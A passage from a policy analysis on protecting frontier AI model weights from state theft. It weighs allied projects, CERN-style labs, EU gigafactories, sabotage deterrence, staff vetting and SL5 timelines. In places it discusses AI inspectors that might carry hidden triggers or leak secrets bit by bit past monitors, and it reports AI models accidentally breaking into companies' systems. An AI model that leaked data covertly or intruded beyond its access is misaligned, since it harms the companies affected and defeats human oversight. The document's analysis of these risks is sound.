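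Confidential computing would have to fill this gap, using accelerators like those in the SL5 draft, which block their host computers from accessing their memory. Once an accelerator was verified as genuine, six founders would send it their shares of the key, encrypted so that only it could read them. The accelerator would rebuild the key inside its protected memory. It would encrypt any new version of the weights before exporting it, using a key split among the founders in the same way.

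If this worked, the host country would provide the building and electricity without being able to read the weights. It would also help against outside spies who had broken into the host's machines. But a government attacking chips on its own soil has physical access, plenty of time and help from its own intelligence agencies, and today's commercial products are not guaranteed to withstand that. The founders could post inspectors from several countries at each site and buy chips that erase their secrets when someone opens them.

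The partners would also have to trust the chipmaker, which installs the identity key that each AI chip uses to prove it is genuine. The leading maker, Nvidia, is American, so a partner might reasonably worry that the US government could force the company to vouch for altered chips.

Hardware in the largest clusters fails every day, and six governments can't approve every restart. They would probably let the machines keep the key for a fixed period, perhaps a week, after which the governments would have to consent again. But a host that found a way to read the key would have it permanently, however short the period.

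The kill switches are meant to help if a host does try to take over, although MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept them. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If one country's switch could stop the whole project, a foreign spy who gained control of that switch could stop it too.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests a safer arrangement. Several countries would regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running as long as enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stay silent to stop the project. This would be awkward to combine with an air gap, because officials would have to carry the messages in by hand or the site would need a line that physically lets data travel only inwards.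 Halting the data centres also wouldn't stop someone from using a copy of the weights that had already been taken elsewhere.

### How more members change the risk

MacAskill sees several advantages in sharing the project, some of which could improve its security. The partners would share the cost, and he thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. But founders other than the United States would supply less than a quarter of the founders' money, so the United States would save only a modest amount at first.

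The partners' control over the supply chain may do more for security. The Dutch company ASML makes machines for producing advanced chips, and no other firm can currently replace them. MacAskill suggests that the project could demand stronger cyber-defences from such suppliers. But his plan leaves Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips and most of the world's server management controllers, out of the founding group. This is meant to make Chinese participation easier, and Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei".

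A shared project might also attract researchers who would refuse to help one country dominate the world. MacAskill thinks these include some of the best American researchers, and that they would be more willing to accept strict security in a shared project. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Finally, a shared project would leave fewer projects for spies to attack, because members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations. Allies left out of an American project might build their own, perhaps with weaker defences, and MacAskill imagines them threatening to sell model weights to China. But a shared project, like a national one, would be a more tempting target.

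MacAskill grants that a project with more actors than a purely American one could be harder to secure. Bostrom expects that preventing espionage would be daunting, even among allies, if the project's staff came from all over the world and some had diplomatic protection. A host country usually cannot search or prosecute a diplomat, so the project might be able to do little more than send a suspected spy home.

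How serious this is depends on what the extra people need to know. Under MacAskill's plan, a company would do the research, and American AI companies already employ many foreigners, so the new risk would come mainly from foreign officials and foreign sites. Officials who vote on releasing a model need to know what it can do and how it behaved in tests, but they don't need its weights or the recipe for training it. Keeping the recipe from them would remove many opportunities for a leak. But it would also make them depend more on what the company and the Americans chose to tell them, which would weaken the check on American power that the project is supposed to provide.

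MacAskill chose the Five Eyes partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. In their 2025 paper, he and Hadshar wrote that limiting an AGI project to those five countries would avoid some problems of trust and export law. The four chip countries in the later plan are outside the alliance, so they would need new agreements with it. American rules on military technology could also prevent the company from explaining its work to Dutch or Korean engineers unless the US government granted an exemption.

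Each government also vets people under its own laws on privacy, employment and access to police and intelligence records. If every member accepted the others' clearances, a spy could apply through the country with the weakest checks. The Manhattan Project accepted Britain's assurances about Fuchs, and URENCO's members left each government to enforce the rules in its own country.

A joint vetting office would be safer. It could combine the records of all nine countries, apply the same standard to everyone and let any founding member keep a person out of the most sensitive jobs. It might also catch people a single country would miss, because a partner's intelligence service may know something about them. But some governments would probably refuse to hand over files on their own citizens, and agencies worried about exposing sources would hold back some of what they know.

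*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026), the first paper in a series funded by Google's charitable arm, describes the risks of foreign sites. A host government, even a close ally, may have the legal power to make a data centre's operator disclose data or change how the centre works. It could also use the site as leverage in a later dispute. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, disrupting their power supply and setting off fire systems, whose water caused more damage. Most of the founding countries in MacAskill's proposal are much safer places to build, but South Korea is within easy range of North Korean weapons.

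The SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to fit into one building, so if every founder ran the best model at home, there would be at least nine complete copies to protect. Brookings recommends deciding country by country which work can go abroad. An allied project could keep its best weights at one or two sites and use the other data centres for experiments on smaller models.

That would protect much better against spies, but the partners would lose some of their protection against the host. MacAskill spreads the data centres out so that no single country can take over the whole project. If all the important weights were in Nevada, for example, the other founders would have to rely on their key shares, confidential computing and American goodwill. Strong confidential computing, the least ready measure in the plan, is the only one that would help against both dangers without trading one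 off against the other.

### CERN for AI

European proposals more often follow the model of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that belongs to its member states. CERN publishes its discoveries and welcomes scientists from around the world, which it can do because a stolen result in particle physics would not endanger anyone.

*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory with about 200,000 advanced Nvidia chips and 3,000 staff. It would cost €31.5 billion over three years. The think tank expects attacks of classes OC3 and OC4 and uses RAND's levels to divide the laboratory into two tiers.

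| Tier | Work | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Research and applications that the laboratory can share | SL1 to SL2 |
| Upper | Models with dangerous abilities, analysis of AI threats, some defensive technology | SL3 for weights, networks and methods; SL4 for staff |

The upper tier's staff vetting would be stricter than its computer security. A state that could not place a spy there might still break in remotely, since the tier's computers would be secured to SL3, which is meant to stop criminals rather than governments. The Centre for Future Generations says that the laboratory may later need SL5 or a third tier. SL5 could be hard to add later because its buildings and chips take years to arrange. The cost estimate has no separate item for security. The plan also calls for fast network links between up to five campuses, but the SL5 draft would forbid such links between weight enclaves.

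*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed plan from the same think tank, addresses the conflict between openness and secrecy more fully. It would make sharing the default and secrecy the exception. Sensitive programmes would have their own staff at a central site and very little contact with outsiders, while other programmes could spread across Europe. This is a sensible solution for work that everyone recognises as dangerous from the start.

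Research that becomes sensitive later would be difficult to protect. Each new programme would spend three months with a panel of independent experts before managers assigned it to a tier, and would then run for five to seven years. An important idea could reach many people before anyone decided to protect it. Petropoulos and colleagues also say that hiding information without a clear security reason could end a programme. That would give researchers a strong incentive to share a result when they were unsure whether it was dangerous.

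The laboratory would publish its safer models, license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies, and offer only remote access to the most dangerous. Each licensed company would give attackers another place to steal weights from. The initial members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. If they all joined, the project would have more than 30 member governments, compared with nine founding members in MacAskill's proposal. The plan does include tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology.

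This level of security may be reasonable for the project's early years. The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to fund neglected approaches to trustworthy AI rather than copy the American companies' methods, and many of these approaches may never interest a spy. But if one of them produced a leading model, the laboratory would attract top-priority attacks that it had not been built to withstand. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a laboratory that would face such attacks from the beginning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, it would centralise frontier training internationally.

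### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU has begun to buy computing power jointly, though it has not built a CERN for AI. A January 2026 law, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU), lets it support "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that private consortia would build and run. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, worth about €30 billion in total. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, notes that the chips will still be American and that the EU had committed only about €1 billion.

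Governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than paying for construction directly, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The EU's purchases can equal up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match them.

Some of the conditions concern security. The law keeps "high-risk vendors" out of the supply chain, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026). The Council of the EU also tightened the safeguards on consortium members from countries outside the scheme, to protect Europe's strategic assets and security. These conditions deal with untrustworthy suppliers and owners, but none specifies which class of attacker a site must withstand. A consortium could therefore meet them all and still have a network that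 a capable state could break into.

Large cloud companies from outside Europe may also be among the main customers. Open Future notes that these companies may keep control of their part of the site, and that their services may be exempt from the overall sovereignty conditions. If several companies trained their own models in one facility, each would have to trust that the others' staff and software could not reach its weights.

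Governments will be guaranteed customers, so they could demand better security as a condition of buying. For example, they could ask for one of the seven sites to be hardened and reserved for the most valuable European models. There is still time to do this cheaply. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* reports that bids were due on 12 November and that officials plan to choose the winners in early 2027. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that building had not started and that companies already doubted whether they would find enough customers. Governments would probably have to pay for defences against foreign states themselves, because bidders unsure of making a profit could withdraw.

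### Shares in companies instead of a shared laboratory

Bostrom thinks other countries could have a stake in AGI without running a laboratory together. In his "open global investment" model, development stays with one or more companies, and investors and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies and could require staff vetting and other measures against spies. It would also promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

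Share ownership has a security advantage over a joint laboratory because shareholders get profits and votes without needing to enter the building or learn how the models work. The United States already limits foreign investors' votes and access to information in defence companies, and could do the same with AI companies. Some secrets might still get out, because publicly traded companies have to disclose more about their business. Bostrom lists this as one reason AI companies had stayed private. Anthropic has since accepted these disclosure requirements by selling shares to the public.

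However, selling shares more widely would not make a company better at stopping spies. The company would still bear only part of the loss from a theft, so Bostrom's model would also need a strong security partnership.

It also has the same conflict as MacAskill's plan between preventing theft and preventing seizure. Bostrom suggests that a company could keep some data centres, and even model weights, abroad, so that its home government would gain less by taking it over. He adds that it should spread its data centres only as far as security allows. That may not be far if top intelligence services want to steal the model, because each foreign site holding the weights would need the same expensive protection as the one at home.

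Bostrom expects foreign investment in AI companies to be much quicker to arrange than a treaty. MacAskill and Hadshar offer a partial counterexample in Intelsat, whose founders signed their first agreement only two years after the American law that began the process, partly because they left the hardest questions for later. But the United States had such a large lead in satellites that the Europeans had little bargaining power. In AI, the United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips, so its partners could hold out for better terms. Once negotiations ended, an allied project would still have to build secure sites, while a company that sold shares abroad could start improving its existing sites immediately.

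## Could including rival states remove the reason to attack?

Public funding, partnerships, a national project and an allied project would all make theft harder. Governments could also give rivals less reason to attempt it by letting China and other excluded states share in frontier AI or the income from it. A government that already had much of what it wanted might not attempt theft, or might use a weaker team instead of mounting a top-priority operation.

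### One project for the whole world

Hausenloy and colleagues go furthest, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would order cloud providers on their territory to block any large training run outside MAGIC. Members would also check each other's enforcement, keep a register of advanced chips, and refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The United States and China could lead the effort, and any country could join.

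In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's allied plan. They accept that the limit would have to fall as training became more efficient, as would the threshold in RAND's legal mandate, which would make the ban harder to police.

The laboratory would have no connection to the internet, and guards would patrol it. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for disclosing secrets. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. This would stop the United States or China from seizing the machines, but the host's security service would have to watch spies from much stronger services.

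Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries may directly reduce security. They suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few carefully selected people did the most sensitive research. This would limit leaks but restore much of the motive for spying, because a country that had given up its own programme and couldn't see inside the only one left would badly want to know what was happening there. They also don't address whether governments would agree to the proposal.

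The United Nations could run such a project instead. In a comparison for Forethought, MacAskill argues that a UN-led project would have more legitimacy than one run by allies and would be more likely to include China, which would lower the risk of a race or a war. But he thinks it is less feasible, and expects it to require more concessions to authoritarian governments and to risk deadlock in the Security Council. Deadlock could directly damage security, because the United States, China and Russia are permanent members of the council with veto power. If the council oversaw the project, any of them could veto the response when its own spies were caught.

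Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that a global project would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and that pressing for one might lead the country to go ahead alone. The United States made a comparable offer in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. By then Soviet spies had already sent home the design of the plutonium bomb, so the offer came too late to remove the motive for that theft.

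### Paying rivals to stop

MacAskill's plan for an allied project would offer rivals some benefits without making them members. A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it could show that it had not trained a model above the limit without permission, and had not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes this would discourage them from stealing model weights.

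Half of the 10 per cent of profits reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, China would get about 1 per cent of the profits, compared with 52 per cent for the United States. China could buy a larger share by joining as an ordinary member, which MacAskill encourages, but he does not propose China as a founder because he assumes Washington would refuse. One per cent is not much to offer a country whose own models trail the American leaders by about half a year, so the offer would have to rely mainly on access to the project's models and to trade.

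Even a generous offer deters spying only if spies get caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation costs a state $1 billion and has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining the weights. Suppose also that a stolen copy is worth less to the state because it has lawful access, and that the state would lose all the benefits of good standing if it were exposed.

| Invented case | Value of a stolen copy | Benefits at stake | Chance of exposure | Expected result of spying |
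|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded state | $100 billion | None | 10 per cent | $19 billion gain |
| State in good standing | $60 billion | $50 billion | 10 per cent | $6 billion gain |
| State in good standing, better detection | $60 billion | $50 billion | 30 per cent | $4 billion loss |

In the second row, the benefits remove two-thirds of the gain from spying but still leave the state better off if it spies. Spying would leave it worse off only if detection improved. Since intrusions by the most capable groups typically go undiscovered for years, the true chance of exposure may be low. The project would therefore still need to monitor its networks and staff closely.

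Members would also have to agree on who was responsible. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, six of the nine founders must consent to a decision that a country is no longer in good standing. Some founders might hesitate to cut off China based on secret evidence from an American agency.

Lawful access would also make distillation easier. The project could limit the number of questions each country asked, but a tighter limit would make a stolen copy more valuable.

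Money may not address excluded governments' greatest fear, which is that the project will come to rule them. *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI improves its systems so quickly that it becomes, in effect, a world government. Governments that expected this might steal the weights, neglect safety in order to catch up, or bomb the data centres. Forethought therefore recommends major benefits for outsiders and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, but is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. It's hard to see what would make the promises credible, because a project strong enough to rule the world could break them. A rival government might conclude that its only protection was to have its own copy of the weights.

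### What members would still want to steal

Full membership would address some of a rival state's fears, since the state could use the models and vote on what the project did. It might still spy to get a method that the project had not shared, or to find out whether another member was running a secret programme. Checking on another member in this way can calm a rivalry if it shows that the member is keeping its word. But an agent with enough access to check on a training run may also be able to copy its results.

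Members can also leave or be pushed out. Britain helped to build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 the US Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with other countries. William Penney, a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, then led the team that built Britain's own bomb, tested in 1952. Researchers who went home from a shared AI project would also take its methods with them. MAGIC's staff would sign agreements not to do similar work elsewhere, but no court could enforce these against a government that wanted to employ its own citizens. The loss would matter less than it did with nuclear weapons if the methods soon became outdated.

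A bargain with China would also not stop thieves outside it. Criminal groups would still want a model to sell or to use for hacking. North Korea might refuse the terms, and an employee might leak the weights, believing that AI should be free to all. The project could safely give up on SL5 only if every state in the top class of attackers stopped trying to steal the weights. Most of the discussion is about China, but Russia's intelligence services alone would make SL5 necessary.

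### Inspection without giving away secrets

Every version of the bargain limits frontier training outside the project, so somebody has to check that countries comply. To tell what a data centre is training, an inspector must learn something about its code, and may pass it on. The better a site is protected against spies, the less a foreign inspector can see. At an SL5 site, escorts and a ban on outside electronics would let the inspector see very little.

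Some checks can be done from a distance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that satellites can spot a large undeclared data centre. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper also describes chips that could detect which country they were in by timing signals from known points, connect only to approved chips, or block the training of models without permission. These features are meant to catch smugglers, and the paper says they would not be perfectly secure. A government with its own laboratories could take the chips apart, or use domestically made chips that lacked the features.

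Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI systems could carry out closer inspections. An AI inspector would examine code and commands inside the data centre and report only whether the site was building a forbidden model. Each yes-or-no answer is a single bit, while the weights of the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier take up 8 trillion bits. Even weekly reports could not carry the weights out, although a dishonest inspector might leak a short secret over many reports.

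The harder problem is getting both sides to trust the inspector. The host would worry that it contained a hidden program to damage the host's models. The other side would worry that the host had altered the inspector, or had shown it harmless code while the real work went on elsewhere. Both could study the software beforehand and run it on jointly guarded machines that never left the building. But the inspector would itself be an AI model, and the problem of finding a trigger hidden in such a model is still unsolved. The three authors call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. It could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy in a few years, but a treaty could not rely on it today.

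### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to use force long before they agree to share. They think a voluntary halt would fail because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject a Manhattan Project for AI, because China would not wait quietly for the United States to dominate it or to lose control of its own creation. Instead, they expect any state that sees a rival approaching such a position to disable the rival's project, by steps that grow more serious:

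1. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their phones and offices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly steal weights, corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy those sites.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects rivals to sabotage its project has little reason to seek dominance, so the threat alone might deter them all from trying. They believe this is already the default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible strategies, describes a similar regime and says it may arise by default.

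If they are right, very strong security could be dangerous. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its largest data centres. China could watch an SL5 site being built and work out how long it had left to spy on or sabotage the project. Burying the site would give China even more time, since the three authors estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction.

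They would therefore defend AI companies against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, but not against the most capable states. They also doubt that a defence against those states would work. It could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals alone make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

The argument is stronger against protecting a project from sabotage than against protecting its weights from theft. Even a site with an excellent air gap can depend on cooling equipment and transformers that a missile could destroy. If good network security kept a rival government from secretly spoiling a training run, that government might have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear-armed rival. It would also know less about the project and might think it more dangerous than it is.

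Leaving a site open to sabotage is risky because no one can build a weakness that only a cautious superpower can use. North Korea, or a criminal group with a strong hacking model, could also use a flaw left for Chinese intelligence to find.

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Early-warning systems can detect a missile launch, but a decisive advance in AI might be a change of method inside an ordinary-looking data centre. A rival could miss it, or attack because of a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, while MAIM requires a government to strike first at a country that has not attacked it, so each side may doubt that the other would do it. Sabotage may also only delay a project, as Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme, particularly if the developer keeps copies of its model elsewhere.

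The three authors partly answer this by proposing that governments spell out in advance which acts would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. These measures need governments that are threatening each other to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on arms control. However, nobody has defined which AI project would justify an attack, whereas the two superpowers broadly agreed on what a nuclear missile was.

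### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China have so far been about accidents and warnings. President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Around the time of the first summit, in Beijing, the White House was accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

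At the second meeting, in Washington in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (NDTV Profit, *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is*). His adviser David Sacks ruled out relying on Chinese commitments, telling Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports both Sacks's remark and a former Chinese ambassador's call for more dialogue.

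Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a review of Chinese and American statements. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has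 only one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for lasting human control.

Neither government's published account includes a proposal to develop frontier AI together, share model weights or let foreign inspectors into data centres. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, as Anthropic's models did at three other companies in 2026, American officials could use the channel to explain the accident before Chinese officials mistook it for the start of a sabotage campaign.

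In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, but neither is responsible for building or securing models. A UN-led project would need the United States, home to most of the leading companies, but in his September 2026 speech to the assembly, Trump argued against efforts to stifle AI's growth. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

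## What would strict security cost in speed, staff and time, and how much would it protect?

The United States and China have agreed on very little that would reduce the incentive to spy, so governments that want to keep frontier models from rivals will have to protect those models themselves. Researchers would work under much the same security restrictions whether governments chose public funding, a partnership, a national project or an international laboratory. Critics object that strict security would slow the work, drive away staff and come too late, and that rivals would catch up within months anyway.

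### Research behind locked doors

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting a company's ideas would interfere with daily work much more than protecting its weights, because the ideas are spread across laptops, documents and conversations. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of the company's designs. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario OpenAI has used to make its staff more alert, in which a spy regularly brings a child to the playground where an employee takes their own and makes small talk about the employee's job.

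At ISL4, the level meant to stop ordinary state operations, researchers would leave their phones and watches outside and use only wired machines. Nobody could open the most sensitive material alone. People could work remotely only from a few approved offices. Security staff would approve foreign travel, check papers and blog posts before publication, ask staff about relationships that might expose them to pressure, and screen people on their way out. Staff with powerful access would have to take holidays, because a stand-in might notice something odd.

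At ISL5, researchers could discuss the most sensitive ideas only in approved rooms, and they would need a formal review, and sometimes a waiting period, to move between the top compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think separating staff this way is especially hard for AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas. Someone who works on training data might have the answer to a problem in another compartment without learning that the problem exists. The company would also have to follow the rules when its systems failed, even if breaking them would let work resume sooner.

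Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much delay this would cause. The delay would probably shrink as AI models took over more of the research. Copies of a model can work inside a sealed network and do not need homes, holidays or visas, so a laboratory that had automated most of its research would have fewer people to vet and confine. But it would have to restrict the models too, limiting which projects each could access, since a model with access to every project could gather all the company's secrets in one place.

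### Foreign staff

ISL5 limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, such as Americans with US clearances, and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. This would be a heavy burden for American companies.

- An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that more than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad.
- International students earned nearly 60 per cent of AI-related doctorates at American universities over the past decade, according to the National Security Policy Center (2026).
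- Immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 American companies on a 2025 list of leading AI start-ups, as IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* (2025) reports.
- When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, and seven were born in China, Metz and Tan report.

These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because many people born abroad have become American citizens and can apply for a clearance.

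Excluding the rest could help the countries that the rules are meant to keep out. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one six years later, 41 of them in companies. Such researchers can now do frontier work in China, so they have less reason to stay where they feel unwelcome. Matt Sheehan, who helped write the study, argues that the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. Even if that is true of hiring in general, it doesn't mean every researcher should have access to the best model's weights.

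Eleven US senators, by contrast, want to bar Chinese citizens from the Energy Department's national laboratories, which approved about 3,200 of them in fiscal 2024, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. The senators argue that vetting cannot remove the risk because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services. Nevo's government-owned data centres would face the same dispute, since he models them on these laboratories. A citizenship rule would not exclude American spies, such as the three at Los Alamos.

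In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). Prosecutors charged him with breaking a law on recordings, but not with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. His lawyer called the allegations out of character. Whatever the facts of this case, someone could use a hidden microphone to learn a training method without access to the weights.

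*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that companies can keep recruiting abroad if they vet people according to risk. This would be less crude than the June export order. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so in response it cut off everyone, including its own foreign employees (Homeland Security Newswire's reprint of the article). Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff from frontier models at all American companies. A presidential memorandum in June instead listed vetting help among the things agencies could offer.

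China also restricts its own researchers. Rules due to take effect on 15 September 2026 require AI specialists at Alibaba and DeepSeek to get government permission to travel abroad, according to 24tv.ua's *Ведущие китайские инженеры в области ИИ больше не могут выезжать за границу*.

### Waiting for a clearance

Even American citizens would wait months for a clearance. An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. The paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision another 126. A Secret clearance, the level below, takes 197 days. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave an earlier figure of 227 days for Top Secret, but it covered only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, so the wait hasn't necessarily grown.

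About 80 per cent of government workers and contractors start work after some quicker checks, before the final vetting decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The estimate uses data from about half of the agencies. An AI company could do the same for ordinary jobs, but someone with access to the weights could do great damage before the investigators finished.

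The government could vet AI staff ahead of other applicants. Its main vetting agency had more than 152,000 investigations pending in mid-2026, up from 98,000 in January. Another 3,000 investigations for AI companies' staff would add about 2 per cent, so the other applicants would wait only slightly longer.

### Customers outside the enclave

An air-gapped SL5 network can't serve the public. A company might drop the air gap and rely on the cap on outbound data, but the cap would have to be very loose. At 32 bits a token, a service with 300 million daily users who each receive 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) would send out about 19 trillion bits a day. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example is 8 trillion bits, so a thief who took over a link with that capacity could copy it in about ten hours.

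The company could instead divide its users among many enclaves, each with its own slow link. It would need more than 2,200 enclaves to bring each link back to 100 kilobits a second, the speed at which a theft takes two and a half years. Compressing the text might reduce this number to several hundred, but images and video would raise it again. Each enclave would hold a complete copy of the model and need all the SL5 protections.

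The practical compromise is to reserve SL5 for research models and unreleased models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows lower-risk models to run outside the enclaves. A company could train a model in an enclave, use it there for research, and later sell access to it, or to a smaller version, from an ordinary data centre.

Once a company put a model on sale, a spy service could try to steal it, so strict protection for a model that is eventually released in full would last only until the release. Delaying the release would extend the protection but reduce sales, especially if a competitor sold its best model immediately. The draft also lets each company decide which of its models need SL5. Because a company cannot widely sell a model kept in an enclave, it has a reason to set the threshold too high. An outside regulator would have less reason to do so.

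### Will it be ready in time?

The SL5 Task Force aims for SL5 to be ready to implement by 2028 or 2029. Companies would then put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months.

The models that most need this protection may arrive before it does. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reports that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. It also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that such self-improvement was a real possibility in the fairly near future, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, thinks SL5 will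 probably come after automated AI research unless something changes.

If a company automated its research at the start of 2028 and SL5 became available only at the end of 2029, its most valuable models would have weaker protection for two years, plus up to six months while the company switched to SL5. The companies' forecasts could be wrong, and they have commercial reasons to sound confident. But even if automation came a year or two later than they forecast, there would be little time to spare.

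Six months is enough only if a company has already finished everything slow. The times in the first two rows below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time needed | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access, two-person approval, no phones in research areas | Weeks to months | Changing habits and permissions |
| Research compartments | Months | Reorganising teams, code and documents |
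| Clearances | About eight months per person | Investigation and decision |
| Shielded, accredited buildings | Years | Planning, construction and inspection |
| Accelerators that can block their hosts | Years | Chipmakers must add the features before the design is final |
| Reliable detection of poisoned data | Unknown | Researchers have not solved the problem |

A clearance takes longer than the six-month period, so the company would have to start vetting people before it decided to move to SL5. Chips are harder still, because a software update can't add most of the missing features to accelerators the company already owns. The company would have to buy new ones or use its existing chips for less sensitive work.

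A theft during those six months would be irreversible, so the company should begin the change about six months before it expects to have a model that needs SL5. It would have to act on a forecast, at the point when managers will find it easiest to put off an expensive decision. If the model arrives earlier than forecast, the company could delay further training until the defences are ready. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it paused a large training run to strengthen its safeguards. A company that waited alone would lose ground to its competitors, but a government could require all its frontier developers to wait.

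### What preventing a theft is worth

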